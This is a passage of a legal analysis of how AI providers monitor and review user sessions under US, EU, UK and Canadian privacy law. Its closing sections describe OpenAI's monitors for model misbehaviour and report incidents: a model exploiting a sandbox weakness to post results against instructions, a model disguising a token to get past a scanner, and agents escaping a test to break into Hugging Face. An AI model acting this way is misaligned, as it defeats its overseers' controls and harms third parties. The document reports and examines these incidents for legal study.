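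States can bring similar cases and win far larger sums. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false public statements about its privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The case did not involve AI sessions, but a provider deciding how to describe human review has to consider 50 state consumer laws as well as the FTC.

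### Monitoring added by a quiet change of terms

Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, promised in its privacy policy not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting out customers' names, addresses and telephone numbers, along with their children's age ranges and gender. It then changed the policy to permit this and applied the new wording to customers who had signed up under the old one. The FTC charged that the original promise was false and that applying the change to data the company had already collected was unfair.

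The FTC objected to the retroactive use. A company can generally change its terms for the future if it tells its customers. FTC staff warned in a February 2024 blog post about AI that a company that quietly loosened its privacy terms to train models on customer data could be acting unfairly or deceptively.

Anthropic's 2025 decision to train on consumer chats by default is only a loose match, because the company announced the change, asked existing users to choose and limited it to new or resumed chats. A closer match would be a provider that promised to delete flagged sessions after 30 days, then edited its help page without telling anyone and kept the old sessions for two years. Users would have relied on the promise when they typed those sessions, and leaving the service would no longer make the provider keep it.

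Smaller edits are harder to classify. Removing a warning from a help page, as Anthropic did with a sentence about what Claude in Chrome can see, doesn't necessarily mean the provider has changed its practice. The outcome under the FTC's tests depends on whether the remaining text would mislead a reasonable reader.

### The federal Wiretap Act

The Wiretap Act of 1968, which Congress extended to electronic communications in 1986, makes it illegal to intercept the contents of a communication. The federal appeals court for California and other western states has held that an interception must happen during transmission. That rule excludes most human review, because a contractor who opens a saved chat hours later is reading a stored record. A classifier that scans a message on arrival is closer to interception, but the provider can rely on two exceptions.

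The first allows a company to record a communication if the company is a party to it or if one party has agreed beforehand, unless the company's purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong such as a breach of privacy. When the administrator types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI is the intended recipient, so it almost certainly qualifies as a party and doesn't need her consent.

Another exception lets the provider of a communication service intercept messages when necessary to deliver the service or to protect its own "rights or property". In the 1970s, courts used it to let telephone companies record callers who were cheating them, as long as the companies monitored little more than the investigation needed. By analogy, it should cover checks for stolen credentials or attempts to copy a model. It fits scans for planned violence less well, since these mainly protect people other than the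 provider. The exception also applies only to communication services, and Judge Corley's ruling on the Tumbler Ridge logs casts doubt on whether ChatGPT is one.

A 2013 decision about Gmail shows how narrowly a court can read the consent in a company's terms. Google had scanned e-mails to choose advertisements. Its terms said it might screen content for objectionable material, but Judge Lucy Koh held that users who accepted this had not agreed to scanning for advertising. She was deciding only whether the suit could continue. Her reasoning helps providers that disclose safety scanning and use the results for safety, but it hurts those that put text collected for safety to unrelated uses.

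### California and the vendor in the conversation

California's Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter than federal wiretap law because it requires every party's consent. Section 631 prohibits reading communications in transit without that consent, and Section 632 prohibits recording confidential ones without it. Victims can claim $5,000 per violation without proving a financial loss, which makes class actions attractive.

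The Act still doesn't fit well when someone uses a provider's own chatbot. Section 631 covers eavesdropping by outsiders, and the provider is a party to the conversation. Section 632 applies to parties too, but only when the speaker reasonably believes nobody is recording. ChatGPT displays a history of saved chats, so a user would struggle to claim that belief.

When a business puts another company's AI between itself and its customers, courts disagree about whether the AI vendor is an outsider to the conversation. Some courts treat the vendor as an extension of the business, like a tape recorder the business has bought. Others ask whether the vendor is capable of using the conversation for its own benefit, even if it has never done so. National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025) discusses this split.

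In *Ambriz v. Google*, the leading case, a Verizon customer claimed that Google had listened to and recorded his customer-service call through its Cloud Contact Center AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* but let him amend it. On 10 February 2025, the court allowed the amended complaint to proceed. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that the product can talk to callers or assist human staff during calls, and that the mere ability to use the calls may be enough for a claim to proceed at this stage. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, traces the test to an earlier decision from the same court, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*.

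Another court used the test in August 2025. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2025), the plaintiff gave her address and card details while ordering a pizza from Domino's, thinking she was speaking to an employee. She was speaking to an AI system run by ConverseNow, which she said used its recordings to improve its own products. The court let her claims under both sections proceed.

These cases matter to the administrator's employer if it builds a customer-service assistant on OpenAI's or Anthropic's API. The provider could argue that it is merely a tool because its business terms rule out training on the chats by default. But it also scans and stores the chats to detect misuse, and a plaintiff could argue that this is use for the provider's own purposes. Safety monitoring would then be the reason for treating the provider as an eavesdropper. Zero data retention or customer-held monitoring would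 weaken the plaintiff's argument by limiting what the provider can do with the text. The argument extends *Ambriz* by analogy, and a court might well distinguish protecting a service from exploiting a conversation.

The test may also be losing influence. *Ambriz* itself has become a much smaller case. National Law Review's *GOOGLE ARBITRATION VICTORY IN CIPA LITIGATION* reports that on 22 October 2026 the court sent three plaintiffs' claims to arbitration because of their agreements with Verizon, Uber and Discover. Eslinger (2026), in *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls*, adds that the judge dismissed the claims of people who had called Home Depot. *Ambriz* set off more than a dozen similar suits, but it has not led to a trial for any of these callers.

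*The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that the test has a deeper problem. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a shopper whose movements on a pet-supplies website were tracked could not sue without a concrete privacy injury. The article suggests that if actual tracking was not enough, the mere possibility of misuse cannot be either. This goes too far for chatbots and telephone calls. The decision in *Popa* depended on how ordinary the information was, and a caller who reads out her card number or a user who describes an illness reveals something much more private. The injury requirement also limits only federal courts, so some plaintiffs could bring the same claims in California state court.

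In *McKie v. Huel*, decided on 26 October 2026, a shopper said that a food company's website had tracked her after she rejected cookies. According to National Law Review's *NO HARM, NO FOUL*, the judge accepted that the cookie banner gave her a reasonable expectation of privacy, but dismissed the case because the tracking covered only one visit and wasn't offensive enough. So a broken privacy promise may be deceptive under the FTC's test without giving the customer a right to sue in federal court.

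### Suits over chatbots and assistants

Such suits are becoming more common. Ruddie's *Chatbot privacy lawsuits* cites a law firm's count of chatbot wiretap cases, which rose from two in 2021 to 30 in 2025. The article comes from a company that sells compliance services, and the count covers only one set of cases against businesses that use AI. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes claims against voice agents, meeting notetakers and built-in assistants.

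The most relevant lawsuit began on 16 September 2026, two days after the Project Lily story. Two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The complaint concerns human review at outside companies, so a ruling might do little to clarify the law on classifiers or on review by OpenAI's own safety team.

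An older suit, from May 2026, accuses OpenAI of passing users' queries and identities to Meta and Google through tracking tools. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hit With Class Action Lawsuit* lists claims under the Wiretap Act and both sections of California's Act. The plaintiff in a similar case against Perplexity withdrew it, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Accused of Handing Over Your Intimate Personal Information*. Sharing data with advertisers is much harder to defend than safety monitoring, but OpenAI's answer to the suit would apply to both practices.

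The dispute most relevant to agents is over Gemini's access to users' emails, chats and video calls. A judge dismissed the suit in July because the plaintiffs hadn't said specifically enough what Google had accessed or what harm they faced, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. This requirement makes hidden monitoring hard to challenge, since the provider has the records that would supply the details. The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and in September Google asked the court to end the case for good. Bowie (2026), in *Google Looks To Toss 'Implausible' Amended AI Spying Action*, reports that Google relies on its privacy policy.

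Ruddie reports that in August, however, another judge declined to dismiss a federal wiretap claim against Otter.ai, whose software joins and transcribes meetings. A meeting assistant records people while they talk, so the wiretap laws apply to it more readily than to an agent that reads delivered mail. The administrator's friend would have a weak claim over his e-mail about leukaemia, because the message had reached her mailbox before the agent opened it. If her agent listened to their video call, California law could require his consent as well as hers.

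None of these rulings and settlements decides whether a provider may scan AI sessions for safety or have staff read the flagged ones. Any answer has to rely on analogies with cases about cameras, e-mail and call centres.

### Would consent or security be a good defence?

Providers would first say that users agreed. OpenAI argued this in August in the suit over Meta and Google, telling the court that the plaintiff had accepted terms and a privacy policy that expressly say prompts may go to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

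Recent rulings in favour of Meta give this argument considerable support. In September 2026, a judge dismissed a claim that the company had collected users' voiceprints without permission. Biometric Update's *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* reports that the user complained that Meta's disclosures were scattered across several documents, none of which used the word "voiceprint". The judge found the disclosures sufficient because they mentioned voice recordings that could identify people. He applied a state computer-access law and did not decide whether Meta had made voiceprints.

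Two months later, another judge dismissed wiretap claims over data that Meta had received from a telehealth website. California's Act required the plaintiffs to show that they had not consented, but they had conceded that they accepted Meta's policies, according to National Law Review's *TERMS AND CONDITIONS APPLY* (2026). If other courts follow these decisions, wording such as OpenAI's "monitoring any Content" could defeat many claims about safety scanning, even if few users have read it.

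A provider can rely on its terms only if users had fair notice of them. *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge ruled that the sign-up and chat screens of xAI's chatbot, Grok, didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms. The law professor Eric Goldman calls that loss embarrassing in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (2026). On 22 October, xAI lost again when it tried to send a dispute about subscriptions to arbitration. Tech Times UK's *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation* (2026) stresses that the judge did not decide whether the subscriptions themselves broke consumer law. These cases were about where users could sue, but a company whose terms don't bind a user to a particular court will have trouble proving that she agreed to monitoring under the same terms.

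Consent is a stronger defence against a wiretap claim than against an FTC action. The FTC acted against Sears even though customers had accepted the licence agreement. A user's consent also may not cover other people. Federal wiretap law requires only one party's consent, but a customer who chats with a shop's assistant has often not agreed to any terms from the AI company behind it.

A provider would next argue that it has to monitor for security. This argument is strong under the unfairness test, where the FTC must weigh benefits, and reasonable under the Wiretap Act's exception for protecting the provider's property. It doesn't justify a misleading statement, because a company can monitor for attacks and still tell users about it. It also doesn't cover contractors who rate ChatGPT's use of emojis. The defence is strongest for automated scanning and staff review of flagged sessions, if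 the provider has disclosed both, and weakest for routine quality review.

### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

On 30 September 2026, a senior official confirmed that the FTC is investigating AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry covers the whole industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that the two companies had used to analyse safety incidents.

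On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic information demands, each more than 50 pages long. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November, it had taken no formal action against either company.

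The FTC's request for privacy policies lets it examine what the companies tell users about monitoring, but public accounts don't say that it is doing so. The incidents behind the inquiry concern what agents did to outsiders. Some agents broke into websites, and one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also links the subpoenas to models that had gone rogue. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that eight states sued OpenAI the same week, alleging breaches of consumer-protection law, but that suit concerns ChatGPT's safety for minors.

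The inquiry could even encourage more monitoring. If the FTC decides that a provider treated consumers unfairly by failing to control its agents, the obvious remedy is to monitor the agents' sessions more closely. The FTC would then struggle to argue that close monitoring is itself unfair, though it could still insist that providers describe it honestly.

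## What do European, British and Canadian laws require providers to tell users?

In the EU, unlike in the US, a user can object to hidden monitoring even if the provider hasn't broken a promise. The GDPR requires companies to tell people how they use personal data, and companies that don't can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The UK has kept most of these rules since leaving the EU, while Canada relies more on consent.

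If the administrator lives in Lyon and has a personal account, the provider owes these duties directly to her because it is the controller for its own safety scans.

### Is "safety and security" a precise enough purpose?

Article 5 of the GDPR allows a company to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The company must describe each purpose in enough detail for an outsider to work out which uses it includes. European regulators have warned for more than a decade that a purpose described only as IT security or improving users' experience is usually too vague.

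"Safety and security" is no more precise. It could mean blocking a stolen account, enforcing a rule against malware, looking for people who may hurt someone, or keeping flagged chats to train better classifiers. Blocking a stolen account protects the administrator, but looking for people who may hurt someone could lead to the police visiting her. A provider would be much safer legally if it named each purpose separately, which it could do in a short notice with a link to the details. OpenAI's wording about preventing misuse "by monitoring any Content" is better than "security" alone because it includes a method as well as an aim. But that wording comes from its US policy, and OpenAI has a separate policy for Europe.

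Companies also need a justification for using data they already hold for a new purpose. Anthropic reserves the right to use flagged chats to "advance AI safety research", even if the user has opted out of training. The GDPR generally treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the company applies safeguards. Anthropic could rely on this rule to study how attacks develop, but less easily for routine work on a commercial classifier.

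### The legal basis

The provider also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Consent doesn't suit safety scanning, because an attacker would refuse it. The most likely basis is legitimate interests, which applies only if the provider has a lawful interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the user's own interests and rights don't outweigh it.

Safety scanning easily passes the first part, since the GDPR's recitals name fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. Necessity is harder to show. A provider may need to score every message, but it would have to explain why it needs to keep a session's full text for two years after a reviewer has cleared the session. The balancing test depends heavily on what users reasonably expect, so a clear notice helps the provider here too.

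The Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* weakens this basis in two ways. The court doubted that "product improvement" could justify Facebook's collection of data from across the web, which users could not reasonably expect. Quality review of chats involves less data, but it is often more intimate. The court also held that a private company cannot normally claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to help the police, because this is unrelated to its business. A provider would therefore do better to justify its scans by the need to keep its own service safe, and to decide each referral separately. A recital in the GDPR supports reporting possible crimes in individual cases.

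In *Mousse* (2025), the court held that a company cannot rely on a legitimate interest it did not disclose when it collected the data. The case concerned a French railway company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying tickets. A provider that never told users about its safety monitoring would therefore have broken the rule on notice, and it probably could not have relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis for the monitoring.

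Users can also object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the provider must tell them about this right clearly and separately from other information. If a user objects, the provider must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It could probably show such grounds for safety scanning, but not for having a contractor rate the style of a reply.

### Notice, and whether monitoring can be covert

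Article 13 lists what a company must tell people when it collects data from them, including the purposes and legal basis, the interests the company is pursuing, the recipients or categories of recipients, and how long it will keep the data or how it decides this. Outside firms that rate chats count as recipients.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the timing rules strictly in a recent case about ticket inspectors in Stockholm. The inspectors wore body cameras, and their company argued that it collected the footage indirectly, which would have let it inform passengers later. According to the court's press release, *GDPR* (2025), observing people counts as collecting data directly from them, even if they do nothing and don't know about it. The company therefore had to give passengers the most important information immediately, for instance on a sign, and could put the rest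 somewhere easy to find. Lewis Silkin's *A CJEU holiday gift* (2025) quotes the court's concern that the company's reading could lead to "hidden surveillance practices".

Article 13 of the GDPR has only one exception of its own, for people who already have the information. Article 14 has broader exceptions, such as when giving notice would take disproportionate effort, but they apply to data that wasn't collected from the person it describes, so they mainly concern bystanders. EU countries can pass laws that restrict notice to prevent crime, but a company can't create such an exception in its terms. On this reading, a provider isn't allowed to scan its users' sessions in secret.

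Article 13 requires the provider to tell the administrator that it scans sessions and that staff may read them. The provider need not alert her each time, so it may keep an individual investigation confidential. Classifier scores may fall under Article 14 instead. In *Másdi* (2024), the court held that Article 14 covered data a Hungarian authority had generated itself for Covid certificates. If it also covers classifier scores, a provider could withhold notice of a particular score where telling the user would seriously impair an investigation.

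The administrator can find out more by using her Article 15 right to a copy of her data, which should include scores attached to her account. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a company must normally name the actual recipients of a person's data if that person asks. In *Pankki S* (2023), it held that a Finnish bank's customer had a right to know when and why staff had searched his records, but not normally the employees' names. OpenAI logs each time its staff open content, so a European user has a good argument that OpenAI must tell her when and why somebody read her chats. The provider could refuse if the answer would harm other people's rights or if a national law allowed it to.

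### Sensitive data, suspected crimes and automatic bans

A provider cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to process health information and other sensitive data. A classifier that looks for suicidal thoughts is designed to infer something about a user's health. Under Article 9, the provider would need either explicit consent or a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Accepting general terms is unlikely to count as explicit consent. The exception for saving lives covers only people who are unable to consent. This is one of the weakest points in the legal case for scanning consumer chats, even when the provider has fully disclosed the scanning.

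Article 10 restricts data about "criminal convictions and offences" to official bodies and to companies that a law has authorised. A flag for suspected hacking may or may not count as such data. A reviewer's conclusion that the administrator attacked a server seems much more likely to count than a low classifier score, which is little evidence of whether anyone committed an offence.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions made solely by software if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Blocking one reply would rarely qualify, but closing an account that someone needs for work might. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said staff had been involved, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their involvement was more than symbolic. A provider can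 therefore avoid Article 22 by having a person genuinely examine each ban, and that person will usually have to read the user's sessions. If a provider bans users automatically, it must say so in its privacy notice, explain the logic involved and let users contest the result.

Article 35 also requires a company to write an impact assessment before it starts high-risk processing. Scanning millions of people's conversations, many of which are about health, almost certainly requires one. The assessment must describe the processing and explain why it is necessary and proportionate. The company doesn't have to publish it, so users may never see the document that best explains the monitoring.

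### When a provider stops being a processor

On a work account, the administrator's employer is normally the controller, and the provider is a processor acting on the employer's instructions. A processor that decides the purposes and means of any processing for itself counts as a controller for that processing under Article 28(10), whatever the contract calls it. For safety monitoring, the rule probably has these results.

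| What the provider does with the employer's data | Likely role |
|---|---|
| Protects its servers against intruders, as the GDPR requires of processors | Processor |
| Runs a content filter that the employer chose and configured | Processor |
| Scans for breaches of its own rules and may suspend the employer's account | Controller |
| Keeps flagged sessions to improve classifiers for all its customers | Controller |
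| Decides to report an employee to the police | Controller |

A provider could argue that the customer told it to scan when they signed the contract, and regulators accept that a processor may offer a standard service. This argument is weaker when the customer has no choice. In June 2026, Anthropic imposed its 30-day retention rule on customers who openly objected, which is good evidence that Anthropic, not its customers, decided the purpose of the processing.

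As a controller, the provider needs its own legal basis and must make sure employees are informed. If the administrator uses the provider's own app, the provider observes her directly, so Article 13 applies. If she uses another company's product built on the provider's API, Article 14 probably applies, and the provider has up to a month to inform her. Her employer must also tell her that the provider receives her data. The provider and the employer may each assume the other has told her.

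A provider may still be responsible under customer-held monitoring. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook page was a joint controller of visitor data that it could not see. By analogy, Anthropic could be a joint controller under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards because its software determines what gets flagged, even though its staff can't read the text.

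### Confidentiality and misleading omissions

The EU's ePrivacy Directive forbids companies from intercepting or monitoring communications without the users' consent. This rule covers services that carry messages between people, so it probably doesn't apply to a conversation with a model. It is less clear whether it applies to a group chat inside an AI app.

Article 5(3) of the directive matters more for agents. It requires a company to get consent before reading information stored on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. An agent that opens a file to complete a task should qualify for this exception. Claude in Chrome takes a screenshot when the user opens its side panel, which is harder to justify because the user may not yet have asked for anything. The GDPR governs what happens to the data once it reaches the provider's servers.

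Consumer law adds a separate duty. Under Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business misleads consumers if it omits material information they need for an informed decision and the omission is likely to change what they decide. Hiding the information, or presenting it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission. This is stricter than the approach of the FTC, which usually doesn't treat complete silence as deceptive.

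Italy's competition authority used this law against Facebook in 2018 for telling new users that the service was free without making clear that it used their data commercially. Italy's highest administrative court upheld that part of the decision in 2021. A consumer group could make a similar argument about quality review, since some people would choose another service, or pay for a more private one, if they knew that contractors might read their chats. The group would find it harder to show that many people would leave over automated safety scanning, which they may expect from any provider.

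### UK differences and recent amendments

The UK relaxed several of its rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection changes took effect in February 2026.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for preventing crime or protecting vulnerable people | Usually legitimate interests, with the balancing test | "Recognised legitimate interests", without the balancing test |
| Withholding notice to protect an investigation | Only where a specific law allows it | Allowed where notice would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime |
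| Suspected offences | The GDPR doesn't mention allegations | The law expressly includes allegations |
| Significant decisions made solely by software | Allowed on three grounds | Allowed more widely if they don't use sensitive data, with a right to human review |
| Misleading omissions | National authorities and courts enforce the ban | The competition regulator can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |

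British law gives providers more freedom to monitor for crime, but they must still tell users they do so. The exception for investigations depends on whether telling users would do harm in the circumstances. A provider might use the exception to conceal an inquiry into one suspected attacker, but it would struggle to show that a general statement about scanning chats would help criminals, since its competitors publish such statements.

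In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems, while giving people an unconditional right to object. They would also excuse some businesses that handle little data from giving notice, but not the large AI providers. The law firm ADVANT Nctm still treated the outcome as undecided in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (June 2026).

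### Canada's findings on human trainers

Canadian regulators have looked more closely than most regulators at what ChatGPT users understood about human review. On 6 May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of a joint investigation. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that every office except Quebec's found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent before training its models on users' chats.

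OpenAI argued that users had agreed by typing their messages, and pointed to a notice that read "Chats may be reviewed and used to train our models", with a link to a help page. In tests by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, this notice appeared only once, when a user created an account. People who used ChatGPT without an account saw it only after sending their first message. The three offices concluded that many users probably didn't understand what training involved, including that human trainers might read their conversations. They also found that OpenAI's filters had left sensitive details in the data.

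OpenAI told the investigators that only a negligible number of Canadians had opted out by October 2023. The offices did not accept this as a sign that users were content, because people who don't know about a practice won't look for a way to refuse it, and until April 2024 users who opted out in the account settings also lost their chat history. The same reasoning applies to any provider that cites a low opt-out rate as evidence of consent.

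Quebec's regulator took a different view because Quebec law focuses on informing people. The regulator accepted the notice for users who had an account or the mobile app, but not for those who saw it only after sending their first message. It also found that the training setting should have been off by default, since Quebec law requires the most private setting unless the user changes it.

The federal regulator decided that OpenAI could now rely on implied consent for training on chats, because it had a better filter and the public knew more about AI. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators made no finding on these later changes for chats. Law professor Teresa Scassa explains in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that the two provinces' laws don't contain implied consent and set their own conditions for its nearest equivalents.

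The federal regulator probably overestimated public awareness, given the surprise over Project Lily four months later. It also based its confidence in the new filter on OpenAI's own evaluations. Still, OpenAI promised to publish a Canadian blog post saying that chats may be reviewed, and to show people without an account a notice before their first message.

The investigation covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has retired, and it concerned training rather than safety monitoring. Canada's federal privacy law also lets a company collect data without a person's knowledge if telling the person would compromise the information and the collection is reasonable for investigating a breach of an agreement or of the law. A provider could use this exception more easily for a specific investigation than for permanent scans of every user. The findings therefore strongly support telling users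 plainly about quality review, but they don't establish that safety review needs express consent.

### The Italian fine that a court annulled

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, brought the best-known European case about an AI provider's transparency. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the case began with press reports about a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. Ten days later, the authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It then let OpenAI resume processing on conditions that included publishing a privacy policy (Chiara, 2025).

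In November 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes this as the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR. The authority found several breaches, including shortcomings in the privacy policy. It also ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

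A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante had lost its authority over the case in February 2024, when the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's base in the EU. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator where a company has its main base leads cases that affect several countries. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024, but the judge found no legal basis for treating those breaches differently.

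The judge annulled the decision after accepting the first of OpenAI's ten arguments, and did not rule on the one about transparency. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is therefore misleading when it says that the ruling overturned the substance of the decision. The annulled decision is not a precedent against OpenAI's privacy notices, but its annulment does not show that they were adequate. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the remaining questions.

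The Garante also fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly because of its privacy policy. OpenAI's winning argument would help Luka only if Luka also had a recognised base in the EU. Both cases concerned privacy policies in general, and neither settled what a provider must tell users about classifiers or staff who read flagged chats.

### Employees whose employer reads the transcripts

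Under customer-held monitoring, the administrator's colleagues may read her flagged sessions. Her employer must then tell her that they may do so, and European human-rights law determines how specific the notice must be.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of an engineer whose employer had recorded his messages on a work chat account for about a week. The employer confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée, then dismissed him. The company had banned private use of its equipment, but it had not told him beforehand how extensive its monitoring was or that it might read his messages. The court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. It told national courts to consider whether an employer gave clear notice in advance, how much it read, why it needed to, and whether a less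 intrusive method would have worked.

A company that tells staff to use AI agents only for work, but doesn't tell them about monitoring, would make the same mistake. The administrator should know before her first session that software scans her prompts and files, which team can open a flagged transcript, how long the company keeps it, and whether it can lead to disciplinary action. The company can't replace this notice by asking for her consent, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

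The same court has tolerated covert monitoring in narrow circumstances. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it accepted hidden cameras at supermarket tills because the manager had a reasonable suspicion of serious theft, the losses were large and the filming lasted only ten days. An employer might rely on this ruling to secretly monitor one employee whom it suspects of stealing data through an agent, but not to scan the whole workforce.

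The EU's AI Act will also require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, a duty that a 2026 amendment postponed until December 2027. High-risk systems include those intended to monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour. A provider would probably say that its scanner is intended to find misuse, not to evaluate staff, but that argument becomes less convincing once a manager uses a flag in a disciplinary case.

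National employment law may require more than notice. In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a say over technology that can monitor them. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's objection to ChatGPT because staff used private accounts whose data the employer couldn't see. Customer-held monitoring gives the employer access to such data, so a German company that adopts it would probably need its works council's agreement first.

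## Must users be told when the monitoring looks for the model's misbehaviour?

The administrator may expect a provider to check her sessions for hacking or fraud, but she is less likely to expect it to check whether its own model obeyed her. Although this monitoring targets the model, the software reads her instructions, her files and whatever the agent opened. She won't learn this from a notice about "abuse detection", which she could reasonably take to mean checks on people who break the rules.

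OpenAI has published much more about this monitoring than Anthropic has, most of it between 20 July and 3 September 2026. In those weeks, OpenAI extended the monitoring from its own staff to its customers.

### From OpenAI's staff to its customers

OpenAI's July post on long-running models described misbehaviour it had seen inside the company. In one test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The instructions for the public benchmark called for results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results to GitHub. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model disguised the token to get it past the scanner, and said so in its comments to the user.

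Such cases seem to be rare. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its staff's coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000 sessions, set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests. None set off an alert of the highest severity. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. But the count leaves out any misbehaviour that neither the monitor nor an employee noticed.

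The monitoring also had gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's monitors did not run on that test, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so the result may be too favourable.

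OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day in August, sets the goal of monitoring the model's written reasoning in "all workloads where the model is connected to tools". Read literally, this includes customers' agent sessions. But OpenAI listed only training, evaluations and its own staff's coding as areas where it had introduced the monitoring, so the report alone doesn't show that the company was monitoring customers this way.

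OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, announced that the company would use classifiers to check the reasoning and actions of its strongest models in public use, and would automatically stop activity that might be unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra two days later, extends this to "all tool-using inference" in the model's public release. OpenAI therefore monitors for the model's misbehaviour when either consumers or business customers run an agent on Astra. Neither post extends this monitoring to OpenAI's older models.

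The customer version resembles the internal one outlined in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Simple detectors run continuously and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated checks, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The expense may be one reason OpenAI has started with its most capable models.

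Inside OpenAI, the most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff, who must pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI didn't explain in either launch post whether its staff also read customers' sessions after such an alert. This is the most important omission for users, since many who would accept an automated check would object to a human reader.

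| Whose sessions | What the provider has announced | Who learns of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | Monitoring of internal coding, and of all tool use by Astra | The employee using the agent, or OpenAI's safety and security staff |
| ChatGPT and Codex users | Monitoring of Astra when it uses tools | The user, who may have to review the action |
| OpenAI's API customers | The same, with some technical limits | The customer's software, which receives an error |
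| Businesses using Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) | Monitoring for agents that go beyond their users' intentions | The customer's security team, and Anthropic without the text |

An OpenAI employee who uses an experimental model at work presumably knows that the company is studying it, but a consumer who has bought a finished product has no such reason to expect that.

### What Anthropic has announced

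Anthropic has addressed its announcements to businesses. In September, it named autonomous misbehaviour as a risk of its strongest models, but its examples of what EFS would look for all concerned misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. Help Net Security reports that by the November beta, the system could also identify agents acting beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

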